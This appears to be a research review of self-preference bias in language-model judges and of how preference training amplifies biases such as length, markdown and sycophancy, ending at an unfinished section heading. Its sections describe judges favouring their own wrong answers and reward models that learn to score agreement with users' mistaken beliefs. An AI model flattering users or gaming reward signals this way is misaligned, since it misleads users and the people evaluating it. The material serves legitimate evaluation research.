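In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) proposed that judges favour their own text because they can recognise it. They fine-tuned models to change how well the models could recognise their own summaries of news articles. Models that were better at this also favoured their own summaries more strongly.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, offered the simpler explanation that judges favor familiar text. They measured familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model can easily predict a text, as it usually can with its own. Judges gave low-perplexity text higher scores than people did, regardless of who wrote it. On this account, a judge can favor its own replies without recognizing them.

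A judge may also prefer its own answer because it still agrees with it. If a model judges a tweet to be offensive, it will write that answer and later approve of it, even without recognising the wording as its own. Any test of the other two explanations has to rule this out, which was difficult in early tests because they used summaries and chat replies, which have no answer key.

### Tasks with known answers

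*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used maths, multiple-choice and coding problems. Eleven judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families compared their own answers with those of seven other models, with each pair shown in both orders. The analysis focused on comparisons in which exactly one answer was correct.

Most of the strong models' self-preference was justified. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer to a maths problem, that answer was the correct one 96.6% of the time. On the other two kinds of problem, the figures for the strongest Qwen and Llama judges were between 81% and 89%.

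When Qwen2.5-72B compared its own wrong maths answer with another model's correct one, it chose its own 86% of the time. On multiple-choice questions, it did so 73% of the time. Stronger models tended to make this mistake more often than weaker ones.

These results are compatible because they have different denominators. Suppose a judge's own answer is correct in 94 of 100 comparisons and the rival's is correct in the other 6. If the judge picks its own answer in 92 of the 94 and 5 of the 6, about 95% of its votes for itself are correct, but it still picks the wrong answer in 5 of the 6 cases where the rival's is correct.

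A developer should worry when a model judge accepts its own wrong answers, whatever the cause. But these cases don't show that authorship matters, because a model that gets a maths problem wrong has often misunderstood it and might accept the same wrong answer from anyone.

### Subtracting gold judgements

Open-ended questions need some other estimate of quality. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, took a majority vote of three models that were not being tested (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3) and called the result the gold judgement. Their measure is

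self-preference = judge's win rate for its own replies − gold win rate for the same replies

Qwen2.5-72B slightly underrated its own replies when judging them against those of Llama 3.1 70B. It gave them a win rate of 52.3%, which was higher than the 50.0% the Llama judge gave them but lower than the gold win rate of 54.5%.

The gold judgements are only a rough guide to quality. On 100 pairs of replies from two Llama models, the larger model won 66% of the time in the gold judgements and 63% in human annotators' judgements, but the two sets of judgements agreed on the winner in only 74 pairs. The three gold models may also share biases with the judge they are used to check.

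A larger problem is that weak judges can score high on self-preference without favouring themselves. Chen, Wang and colleagues report a self-preference of 41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B and only 2.1 points for Qwen2.5-14B, and they conclude that larger models are less biased. But the smaller model's replies were compared with those of Llama 3.1 70B and presumably deserved to lose nearly every time. If they deserved to win 8% of the time and the model picked winners at random, it would pick itself about 50% of the time and score about 42 points.

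This also explains why the two Chen studies seem to disagree about how model size affects self-preference. Small models judge badly in general, and their own replies are often the worse ones, which gives them more chances to overrate themselves. Large models judge well overall but still favor their own replies in the few cases where those replies are wrong.

### A baseline without the judge's own reply

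Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested directly whether a judge is more lenient with its own bad answers than with other models' bad answers. Their method has four steps:

1. Find a question on which the judge's answer was worse than a reference answer.
2. Show the judge both answers and record the probability that it votes for its own.
3. Replace the judge's answer with another model's answer that also lost to the reference, and record the probability that the judge votes for that one.
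4. Subtract the second probability from the first, and average over questions.

Here is an invented example with three questions:

| Question | Vote for its own wrong answer | Vote for another model's wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.70 | +0.10 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.65 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.60 | +0.10 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.65 | +0.05 |

The judge wrongly votes for its own answers 70% of the time and for other models' wrong answers 65% of the time, so only the five-point difference can count as self-preference. The rest is poor judging, which a test using only the judge's own answers could not separate from self-preference.

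Roytburg and colleagues applied this to the models and datasets from four earlier studies. These are some of the results, with "worse" meaning incorrect for multiple-choice questions and less favoured by other models for chat replies and summaries:

| Judge | Task | Votes for its own worse answers | Votes for others' worse answers | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Multiple choice | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
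| Qwen2.5-72B | Multiple choice | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Multiple choice | 35.5% | 35.2% | +0.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Chat replies | 43.5% | 20.6% | +22.9 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Chat replies | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 |

The tiny Qwen model's judgments were indeed no better than chance. Llama 3.1 8B misjudged other models' wrong answers as often as its own. The two large models favored their own wrong answers by about 20 points, but these figures are based on only 58 and 50 questions because strong models make few mistakes.

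The GPT-4 result does not fit the recognition theory well. On the same kind of summaries that Panickssery and colleagues used, GPT-4 judged its own worse summaries more harshly than other models' worse summaries. GPT-3.5 showed the same pattern. However, the quality labels came from GPT-5, so these results depend on GPT-5's ratings of which summaries were worse.

Overall, 51% of the earlier results (each for one judge on one dataset) remained statistically significant. Roytburg and colleagues attribute an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference to poor judging. The 89.6% figure probably understates the bias, because it appears to be an average of percentage reductions, in which a judge that was harder on itself than on others counts as a reduction of more than 100%. Among the results that stayed significant, self-preference fell by an average of about 75%.

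The baseline depends on finding comparable wrong answers. A judge could prefer its own wrong answer because it believes that answer, while the other model made a less tempting mistake. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by using only cases where both models gave the same wrong answer, and got similar but less precise results. Conversely, if some of the comparison answers came from the judge's own model family, a preference for that family would raise the baseline and hide part of the effect.

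### Replies of equal quality

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) left out bad answers and compared replies of similar quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored replies from 20 models to 100 prompts, and two replies counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points of each other on a 10-point scale. Each model then compared its own replies with equally good ones from other models, seeing each pair in both orders.

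Eight models favoured their own replies, nine favoured other models' replies, and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own reply in both presentation orders in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in only 19.3%, against a baseline of 42.2%. A judge can therefore favour or disfavour its own replies, and a model's strength doesn't predict which.

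The scores for four of the models mean little, because these models picked a clearly better reply over a clearly worse one only 51% to 55% of the time. Two of them, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, normally reason at length, so the instruction to answer with a single letter may have lowered their accuracy.

The baseline also fails to correct for a judge's preference for some style, although the paper maintains that it does. To calculate it, Yang, Hu and colleagues took pairs of replies by other models, designated one of them as the target, and counted how often the judge chose the target in both orders. But the choice of target is arbitrary, so a judge that always picked the same winner in both orders would choose the target about half the time, whatever style it preferred. The baseline therefore corrects for judges that follow position, but LongCat will still score as self-preferring if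 it writes in a layout that it would prefer from any author.

Comparing several judges on the same replies deals with that problem better. In the study of science summaries described earlier, Zarei and colleagues had one model that both wrote summaries and judged them. Its scores for its own summaries were within 1.5 points of the other three judges' average. GPT-4o-mini scored a Qwen model's summaries 13 to 16 points above the average, while GPT-OSS-120b scored the same summaries 10 to 15 points below it. Judges can evidently score a model unusually high or low even when they have no connection with it. One self-judging model is too few for a general conclusion, but a gap between two judges is clearly not enough to show self-preference.

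The largest self-preference figure in the recent literature, up to 73.3 percentage points, comes from *Structural Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Piaget, Rosselet and Gaspoz, 2026). Four language models judged 8,000 blind comparisons of word definitions taken from five English dictionaries and the same four models. The judges also chose whichever definition came first 65.7% of the time. Definitions suit this test because they are short and leave little room for formatting. The self-preference figure still calls for caution because definitions can differ in clarity, and the gap counts as bias only to the extent that the model's definitions weren't clearer than the dictionaries'.

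### Models of the same family

A judge may favour replies from other models in its family, even if it never sees its own. Awuni and colleagues compared judges on the same replies and found an average advantage of 6.7 points when the judge and the writer came from the same family. The judging was unreliable, with 55.4% of verdicts changing when the replies swapped places. The models tested date from 2024.

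The advantage is large compared with the differences between models on leaderboards. Among the top ten models in one version of AlpacaEval's length-controlled ranking, the typical gap between neighbours was 1.09 points. A 6.7-point advantage would exceed eight of the nine gaps.

Awuni and colleagues also tested the familiarity theory by measuring how predictable each reply was to each judge. Judges assigned words in same-family replies about twice the probability, on average, of words in other replies. When predictability was added to the statistical model, the estimated effect of family fell by 61%. This is the best support so far for Wataoka and colleagues' explanation, though it is only correlational. Models from one family share training data, which could make them both write alike and favor the same qualities in a reply.

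In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that a judge tends to favour a chat model trained on data generated by a model related to the judge. This held whether the judge and the data generator were the same model, one descended from the other, or both belonged to one family. The bias can therefore extend to another company's models. If the shop fine-tuned a small model on replies written by Gemini and then asked Gemini to compare it with a rival, the small model could have an advantage because it had learned to write like Gemini.

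This kind of relationship is hard to spot from a model's name. Many developers train on the outputs of other companies' models, and a leaderboard operator may not know which ones.

### Tests on models from 2026

Most of the studies so far used models that are now one or two years old. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer ones, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. To remove differences in wording, the researchers had each model choose 20 ingredients for a story from a fixed list of 200 sentences instead of writing anything. All ten models then scored the resulting sets from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had chosen them.

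Seven of the ten judges gave their own sets higher scores on average. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly all the other judges also scored its sets highly. Chae and colleagues adjusted for how good each model's choices were and how high each judge's scores tended to be, and left out two judges that gave almost everything the same score. The average self-preference fell to 0.003 points.

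They take this as evidence against the familiarity explanation, because each model had recognisable selection habits and so should have found its own sets familiar. The argument is weak because Wataoka and colleagues' theory concerns how predictable the text is, and here every judge read sentences from the same list. The experiment does show that similar taste in content isn't enough to produce self-preference on this task.

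### Labels that name the author

Chae and colleagues found a clearer effect in their second experiment. They paired a judge's own story sets with sets from another model that the judge had scored about equally. They then told the judge that each set was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Half of these labels were false.

| Actual author | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
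|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the average score by 0.43 points, and the real author made almost no difference. Six of the ten judges scored sets higher when they were labelled as the judge's own, and lower when they were labelled as another model's, than when they had no label. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for sets labelled as their own, and GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for sets labelled as another model's.

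In a follow-up with written research proposals, labeling a proposal "your own" raised its overall score by about 0.2 points out of 10. The label raised scores for novelty and excitement but slightly lowered those for feasibility, so the judges weren't simply more lenient toward work labeled as theirs.

Because the labels didn't name a model, reputation can't explain the results. It may have affected an earlier experiment, *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni et al., 2025), in which the name "Claude" raised scores and the name "Gemini" lowered them. As a result, Claude looked biased towards itself and Gemini against itself, but both may have been responding to the models' reputations.

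### Whether human raters do the same

Human raters can rarely favour their own replies, since Arena voters and annotators compare text that models wrote. The nearest equivalent to testing a model for self-preference would be to have people write replies and then judge them blind against other people's. The studies above didn't include such a test, so they don't show whether people or models have the stronger self-preference.

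Some of the causes probably apply to people too. An online discussion of Panickssery and colleagues' work points out that someone who answers a subjective question and later marks the answer is more likely to approve of it than a second person would be. This can happen without vanity, simply because the person still holds the same opinion. *Label Effects* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that labels also affect both kinds of rater, and describes people and language-model judges as relying on a shared shortcut when they assess trust. Arena's voters favoured models from the same organisation as the model they had just been talking to, even though the names were hidden.

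### Hiding the author, rewriting and reasoning

The easiest remedy is to hide authorship from the judge. Most pairwise comparisons already omit the names, but a system that asks a model to improve "your previous answer" supplies the same label that shifted scores in Chae and colleagues' experiment. A developer can present the draft as anonymous text, which removes the effect of the label but not any preference for familiar wording.

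Rewriting both replies in one style is meant to reduce the effect of wording on the judge's choice. When Chen, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite replies in an "attractive" style, the self-preference of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points, and that of the 70B version from 3.3 to 1.4. Some of the smaller model's drop may be an artefact, because if rewriting improves weak replies, they deserve more wins, and even a judge that picks at random will seem less biased. Rewriting can also hide real differences in clarity or introduce mistakes, so it suits comparisons of content better than comparisons of writing.

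Longer reasoning reduced self-preference in some studies but not in others. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned at length before the verdict. With the stricter baseline, Roytburg and colleagues found no consistent benefit, and Qwen judges became more self-preferring. Yang, Hu and colleagues also saw slight increases in self-preference in some cases. Asking judges to choose a winner on five separate criteria worked better in their study, cutting the bias of four strongly self-preferring models by an average of 31.5%. Chen, Wang and colleagues measured a self-preference of 4.8 points in a model trained to reason and built on Qwen2.5-32B, compared with 2.6 for the ordinary chat version.

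These findings are consistent if reasoning mainly helps a judge notice errors. The judge would then reject more wrong answers from every author, including itself, but would still be as lenient towards itself as before. Reasoning is still worth the extra compute on maths or code, where the developer wants the right answer to win and the reason the judge used to miss it matters little.

### Judges from other families

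Using a judge unrelated to either model is the most direct protection, and the evidence for a family effect is good enough to justify it. When that isn't possible, a panel with one judge from each family reduces the advantage each model gets from its own judge. In Awuni and colleagues' data, Gemma gained 8.4 points from its own judge and Llama gained 3.4. In a panel of four, each judge counts for a quarter, so Gemma would gain 2.1 points and Llama about 0.9. Gemma's net advantage over Llama would then be a little over one point, compared with 8.4 if a Gemma model were the only judge.

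Awuni and colleagues found that moving away from an even balance of model families on the judging panel changed 18.5% of pairwise outcomes. A developer with enough judges can exclude both writers' families from each comparison, but should also check which models supplied the judges' training data, because a judge with a different name may have been trained on output from one of those families. An unrelated judge can still favour one model's output, as GPT-4o-mini did with the Qwen summaries, so it is safer to use several judges and compare their verdicts with human votes on a sample.

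## How training on biased votes changes a model

Biased votes change how a model writes when they are used in preference training, whereas on a leaderboard they only make its score better or worse than it deserves. If raters slightly prefer long replies, a reward model can learn to score long replies well above short ones, and a chat model trained on those scores can end up writing long replies nearly all the time.

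### How a small lean becomes a large habit

Reinforcement learning from human feedback tries to raise the average reward while keeping the model close to its starting point, since a model that drifts too far may write strange text that happens to score well. Developers usually train the model to maximise

average reward − β × average of log(new probability / old probability)

Both averages are over the trained model's replies. The second average, called the KL divergence, is zero if the model hasn't changed and grows as it moves away from the original model. A small β penalizes this movement only lightly.

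At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one reply to another can't improve the total. This requires reward − β × log(new probability / old probability) to be the same for every reply to a given prompt. Rearranging gives the standard result:

new probability is proportional to old probability × exp(reward / β)

Suppose 30% of a model's replies are long, the long and short ones are equally good, and the reward model gives each long reply one unit of undeserved reward. With β = 0.5, training multiplies the weight of long replies by exp(2), or about 7.4, raising it from 0.30 to 2.22, while the weight of short replies stays at 0.70. Long replies then make up 2.22/2.92, or 76%, of the model's replies. With β = 0.2, the multiplier is exp(5), or about 148, and long replies make up about 98%.

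A reward gap of one unit is a fairly large lean, since in the Bradley-Terry model it means the long reply wins 73% of votes. But a much smaller lean can have the same effect if β is lower. If long replies win only 55% of votes, the reward gap is 0.2, and with β = 0.1 their share of the model's replies still rises from 30% to 76%. Training multiplies the odds of a long reply by the odds in the votes (55 to 45) once if β is 1, and ten times in succession if β is 0.1.

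Real training stops short of this ideal solution, and rewards vary among long replies, so the formula is a guide to the direction and rough size of the change. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, used it to determine when training makes a behaviour more common. They studied agreement with a user's mistaken belief, but the mathematics also applies to length.

When β is large, a behaviour spreads if replies that show it score higher on average than replies that don't. When β is small, the highest-scoring replies matter most, so a few long replies with very high scores can make long replies more common even if long replies score lower on average than short ones.

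The reward gap depends on the average log-odds of the votes, so a majority of votes isn't always enough to create it. Suppose long replies win 60% of votes in nine out of ten comparisons and 1% in the tenth. They win 54% of votes overall, but the tenth comparison is so lopsided that their average log-odds is negative, and a reward model that fitted these votes perfectly would score long replies lower on average.

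Shapira and colleagues point out that training has little to amplify if the starting model almost never shows the behaviour. This protection is weaker when β is small. If 1% of replies are long at the start, one unit of undeserved reward raises their share to 7% with β = 0.5 and to 60% with β = 0.2.

Shapira and colleagues then tested the prediction on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer. They generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. As a simple substitute for training, they sampled several replies from a chat model and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of samples grew, agreement became more common on the questions where agreeing replies had scored higher and less common on the others.

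### The founding experiment on length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the benefit of this kind of training comes from answer length. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models in three settings. WebGPT has general questions with human votes. Stack has technical questions from Stack Exchange, where the answer with more upvotes counts as preferred. RLCD has conversations without votes, in which a model was instructed to write one helpful reply and one unhelpful reply.

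| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer reply preferred in the data | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
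| Win rate over starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate of the longest of eight untrained replies | 48% | 57% | 52% |

To separate the effect of length from other improvements, Singhal and colleagues sorted replies into bands 20 tokens wide and compared rewards within each band before and after training. If training had made replies better at a given length, rewards would have risen within the bands. On WebGPT, they hardly rose. Nearly all the gain came from a shift toward longer replies, which already scored higher.

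The 2% figure is a rough estimate because few WebGPT replies had the same length before and after training. In a second run with a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model, the lengths overlapped more, and the figure was 15%. Stack replies had less room to grow because they started close to the 256-token limit.

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that scored replies only on how close they came to a target length, such as 156 tokens for WebGPT. Models trained with this formula won about as often as those trained with the reward model.

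The winners were picked by simulated raters built from OpenAI models, which may have favoured length themselves, but that can't be the whole explanation. On WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight replies from the untrained model produced longer text than the length-only training did, but won much less often. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for moving away from the starting model discouraged repetition, so the model had to reach the target by adding description. When they removed the penalty, replies grew even longer, but the win rates on these two datasets fell to 53% and 51%.

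So a higher win rate after preference training doesn't show that the reward model taught the chat model anything except to write more.

### Countermeasures that failed

Singhal and colleagues tried seven ways to stop the growth in length. Each cell below gives the average number of tokens and the win rate against standard training.

| Training | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 100, 42% | 203, 42% | 59, 37% |
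| Standard | 230, 50% | 257, 50% | 94, 50% |
| Stronger penalty for moving away | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |
| Rescaled rewards | 128, 49% | 249, 46% | 82, 41% |
| Penalty for length | Failed to train | Failed to train | 72, 44% |
| Long replies left out of training | 127, 48% | Failed to train | Failed to train |
| Preference data balanced by length | – | 148, 57% | 82, 44% |
| Mismatched replies added as rejected examples | 139, 49% | 256, 58% | 112, 44% |
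| Reward model trained only on uncertain pairs | 141, 44% | 244, 44% | 97, 50% |

No method worked in all three settings. Balancing the data so that longer replies won no more often than shorter ones worked on Stack, where the trained model wrote less than the starting model and still beat standard training. But the WebGPT reward model trained on balanced data picked the preferred reply only 52.6% of the time, barely better than chance. On RLCD, the reward was still strongly correlated with length (0.62) after balancing.

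Some of these failures were partial. On WebGPT, three methods cut output length by about 40% and still won 48% or 49% of comparisons against standard training, which suggests that the extra 90 to 100 tokens added very little.

### Why reward models exaggerate a lean

In the WebGPT data, the longer reply won only 55.7% of the time, yet the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. To find the cause, Singhal and colleagues tracked the reward model's predictions on individual pairs during training. On most pairs, the two replies' scores stayed close together, which suggests that the model learned little from them. Its confident predictions, right or wrong, mostly favoured the longer reply.

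A vote for a reply can reflect its accuracy, clarity or tone, but these are hard to learn from a few thousand examples. Length is easy to learn, so a reward model may rely on it even when length predicts the votes only slightly better than chance. The correlation with length may overstate this bias, since Reber and colleagues got much smaller estimates by rewriting replies twice than by comparing simple averages.

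Reinforcement learning doesn't always lengthen replies. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on votes about harmlessness, its scores fell slightly as replies got longer, and the chat model's replies didn't grow. A short refusal is often the most harmless answer. So replies grew in the other experiments because of what the rewards favoured, and a different bias in the data would presumably produce a different habit. Zhang and colleagues found that a few hundred biased pairs can make a reward model score bold text much higher, which fits this account.

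### The same effect without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from the same objective. Rearranging the reweighting formula gives

reward = β × log(new probability / old probability) + a constant for each prompt

DPO uses the right-hand side as an implied reward, so a lean in the votes raises the probability of longer replies directly.

In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on two sets of human votes. Preferred replies were only slightly longer than rejected ones (79.6 tokens against 75.7 for conversations, and 37.9 against 35.2 for summaries). After training, the model's replies were about twice as long on average as those in the data. Lower values of β gave longer replies, as the formula predicts. Singhal and colleagues also tried DPO in their three settings.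 Replies got longer in all three, growing from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT but only from 59 to 68 on RLCD.

Park and colleagues found that DPO's implied reward correlated little with length on the replies in the dataset. But length explained 30–46% of the variation in reward on the trained model's own replies, which were longer. They conclude that the bias appears when the model writes replies unlike any that people voted on.

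Part of that correlation may come from how the implied reward is calculated. This reward sums a term for every token, and on text that the trained model wrote, those terms are positive on average because training has made the model's own wording more likely. A longer reply would then tend to score higher even if the votes didn't favor length. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) similarly argues that the method is sensitive to length by construction. A version designed to remove this sensitivity shortened replies by 10–40% and performed better than the existing methods in the comparison.

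Park and colleagues corrected the problem by subtracting a small amount of reward for each token, which gives more weight to pairs in which the shorter reply won. Replies stayed much closer to their original length, and the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, didn't change significantly on either dataset.

### What recent preference data favours

Later studies have found other biases that training could amplify. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when only one reply in a pair from a widely used training set contained jargon, annotators had chosen that reply 54.4% of the time. They report that, on controlled pairs, reward models trained on this data favoured jargon far more than people did and disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. They found a similar level of disagreement for vagueness.

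In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) searched seven preference datasets for patterns in what raters preferred, without deciding in advance which patterns to look for. They trained a small network to break down the difference between two replies into a few recurring features, had a language model describe each feature, and estimated each feature's effect on the win rate with length held constant.

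In Arena's votes, responses with markdown formatting had a win rate 19 points higher, and responses that refused the request had a win rate 31 points lower. In HH-RLHF, a dataset of votes by paid annotators, the win rate was 14 points lower for responses that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question, and 7 points higher for responses that gave advice without first asking a clarifying question. A customer support model trained on HH-RLHF might become less likely to ask for an order number.

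These are correlations, but as Movva and colleagues point out, a model can learn to reward or penalise a feature whether or not it caused the votes. In the Community Alignment dataset, replies that emphasised sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower, apparently because the prompts had nothing to do with the subject. A reward model trained on these votes could wrongly learn to penalise that emphasis even where sustainability is relevant.

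Biases also differ between datasets. Flippant jokes helped a reply in votes from Arena and Reddit but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Developers often mix several datasets, so the habits a model learns may depend on how much of each they use.

Amplification also affects legitimate preferences. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of Community Alignment's annotators prefer paragraphs to lists. If everyone voted only on that preference, lists would win 82% of comparisons. With β = 0.5, a model that started with lists in half its replies would then use them in about 95%. Readers who prefer paragraphs would rarely get them, even though no vote was biased.

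*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that human votes are less to blame. The researchers had a language model grade how far each reply agreed with the user in three datasets of human votes. In Arena, the preferred reply agreed with the user more than the other reply did in 28.4% of comparisons and less in 19.8%, with the rest equal. The corresponding figures were 35.5% and 24.9% in HH-RLHF, and 15.8% and 14.3% in Community Alignment. The preference for agreement was often largest where the user was right, so the researchers conclude that it is weak and doesn't support the idea that raters generally reward flattery.

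A bias this size could still matter after training. Excluding the equal pairs, the more agreeable reply won about 59% of the time in both Arena and HH-RLHF. That is within the range of the length biases in Singhal and colleagues' three datasets, which were enough to produce large changes. But agreement is harder to detect than length, so a reward model may not exaggerate the bias toward it as much.

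Bhattacharjee and colleagues also trained a small Llama model with a language-model judge's rubrics as the reward. After 1,000 steps, rubrics that stressed values such as supportiveness produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than rubrics that played those values down. The researchers had picked values likely to cause trouble, and randomly chosen values sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it. A bias in the reward doesn't always seem to produce a large bias in the model, at least in a single short run.

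### Debiased reward models

Training a reward model on pairs in which the rejected reply has an unwanted feature can reduce the model's bias toward that feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither reply had the feature, asked GPT-4o to add it to the rejected reply, and trained reward models further on the new pairs. Across five features, the share of controlled pairs on which the reward models disagreed with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and RewardBench scores barely changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length.

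For lists it rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, and for flattery from 40.6% to 44.4%. The original reward models favoured lists about as much as people did and flattery slightly less than people did, so training them to penalise these features made them worse. A developer therefore needs to know how much people like a feature before correcting for it.

Changing a few labels can have a large effect on a reward model. Movva and colleagues found Arena votes in which people had preferred an unsafe reply to a refusal, and reversed up to 1,000 of them. A reward model trained on the original votes picked the safe reply in 8.9% of a benchmark's safety tests, where guessing would score 25%. Training on the changed votes raised this to 46.2% and barely affected the model's other scores. The voters may have honestly preferred the unsafe replies, so a developer who reverses their votes is overruling them in favour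 of a stated standard.

For length, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, used a more flexible correction:

1. Train an ordinary reward model.
2. Train a small second network to predict its scores from length alone.
3. Train the reward model further to predict the votes while reducing the correlation between its scores and the second network's predictions.
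4. Alternate between the two networks, so that the second keeps up with whatever length bias remains.

The fitted curve rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens and then flattened, so subtracting a fixed amount per token would correct long replies too heavily or short ones too little. Zhao and colleagues compared their method with such a penalty and with ODIN, which splits the reward into a length score and a quality score. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B, with each reward model relabelling 8,000 pairs for DPO:

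| Reward model | Accuracy when people chose the longer reply | Accuracy when people chose the shorter reply | Tokens after training | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.9% | 47.6% | 267 | 57.4% |
| Fixed penalty per token | 79.4% | 51.8% | 250 | 57.8% |
| ODIN | 76.8% | 56.7% | 214 | 58.0% |
| Fitted length curve | 69.1% | 66.4% | 189 | 59.5% |

When people had chosen the shorter reply, the ordinary reward model was right less than half the time. Its overall accuracy of 66.4% hid this, because people had chosen the longer reply in 58% of the test pairs. The fitted curve raised overall accuracy only to 67.3%, but it made accuracy nearly equal for pairs where people had chosen the shorter reply and pairs where they had chosen the longer one. With Qwen2.5-7B, the same method shortened the trained model's replies from 254 to 174 tokens and raised the length-controlled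 win rate from 58.6% to 62.2%.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that removing all correlation with length may also remove credit that detailed answers deserve. Correcting one feature at a time may miss the effects of feature combinations. *Preference learning in shades of gray* reports that length, toxicity and similar features each had only a weak effect on preferences in HH-RLHF, but that their interactions mattered.

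### Whether training improves quality too

There is good evidence that preference training improves a model's replies as well as lengthening them. Park and colleagues compared strongly trained models that had a length penalty with weakly trained models that didn't. Although the two groups wrote replies of similar length, the strongly trained models' win rates against the dataset's preferred replies were close to 20% higher on conversations and 15% higher on summaries.

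Reducing the length bias may help a model learn the other preferences in the data. In ordinary DPO on conversations, replies nearly doubled in length during the first tenth of a pass through the data. The win rate peaked at that point, and further training lengthened replies without raising it. With the length penalty, the win rate kept rising over two passes and finished higher, with replies about half as long.

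But an improvement in quality doesn't cancel the bias. Suppose the reward is a quality score plus one undeserved unit if the reply is long, and that long and short replies are equally good in the starting model. With β = 0.5, training raises average quality, but it still raises the share of long replies from 30% to 76%, however strongly the reward favours quality. A long reply can be almost a full unit worse than a short one and still earn the higher reward.

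The size of the real improvement is uncertain because language models judged all of these comparisons. Matching or correcting for length removes one of the judges' known biases but leaves others, such as a preference for markdown, that training may also have exploited. A stronger test would have people compare replies of similar length and layout from before and after training.

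## Why one overall vote misses requirements

Biased votes can teach a model to write longer or tidier replies than people need. They can also fail to teach it something people do need. An unchecked requirement is something a reply had to do that the rater wasn't asked, or wasn't able, to verify, such as stating the shop's correct return limit. The argument that preference training neglects such requirements has five steps:

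1. An overall vote combines everything the rater noticed about the two replies.
2. Some requirements take effort, expertise or a longer conversation to verify, so many raters don't notice when a reply fails them.
3. Raters who haven't noticed a failure decide on what they can see, such as length, layout and tone.
4. Preference training makes the kind of reply that wins votes more common.
5. Training therefore gives no credit for meeting a requirement that nobody checks, and works against it if the replies that meet it look worse.

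There is a reasonable objection to each step, and much depends on how many raters check.

### The boots example in numbers

Suppose Reply A's thanks, sympathy and bullet points add 1.2 to its log-odds of beating Reply B, and its three failures subtract 2.0 if the rater notices them. These numbers are invented. If c is the share of raters who check the requirements, then

P(A wins) = (1 − c) × logistic(1.2) + c × logistic(1.2 − 2.0)

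Raters who don't check choose A 77% of the time, and raters who do check choose it 31% of the time. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the reweighting formula for preference training, with β = 0.5, to a model that starts by writing half its replies like A and half like B.

| Raters who check | Votes for A | Replies like A after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 92% |
| 10% | 72% | 87% |
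| 30% | 63% | 75% |
| 59% | 50% | 50% |
| All | 31% | 17% |

If 10% of raters check the requirements, A wins 72% of the votes even though it meets none of them. B ties with A only when about 59% of raters check.

Developers can reward a model directly for meeting some requirements, because a program can count words or check whether a reply asks for the order number. This is a good reason not to train on votes alone, but it doesn't change what a model learns from the votes.

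Even if every rater checked the requirements, A would still win 55% of votes if noticing its three failures lowered its score by only 1.0. A response can therefore win despite failing requirements, either because raters miss the failures or because they notice them but don't mind much.

### How many raters notice a failure

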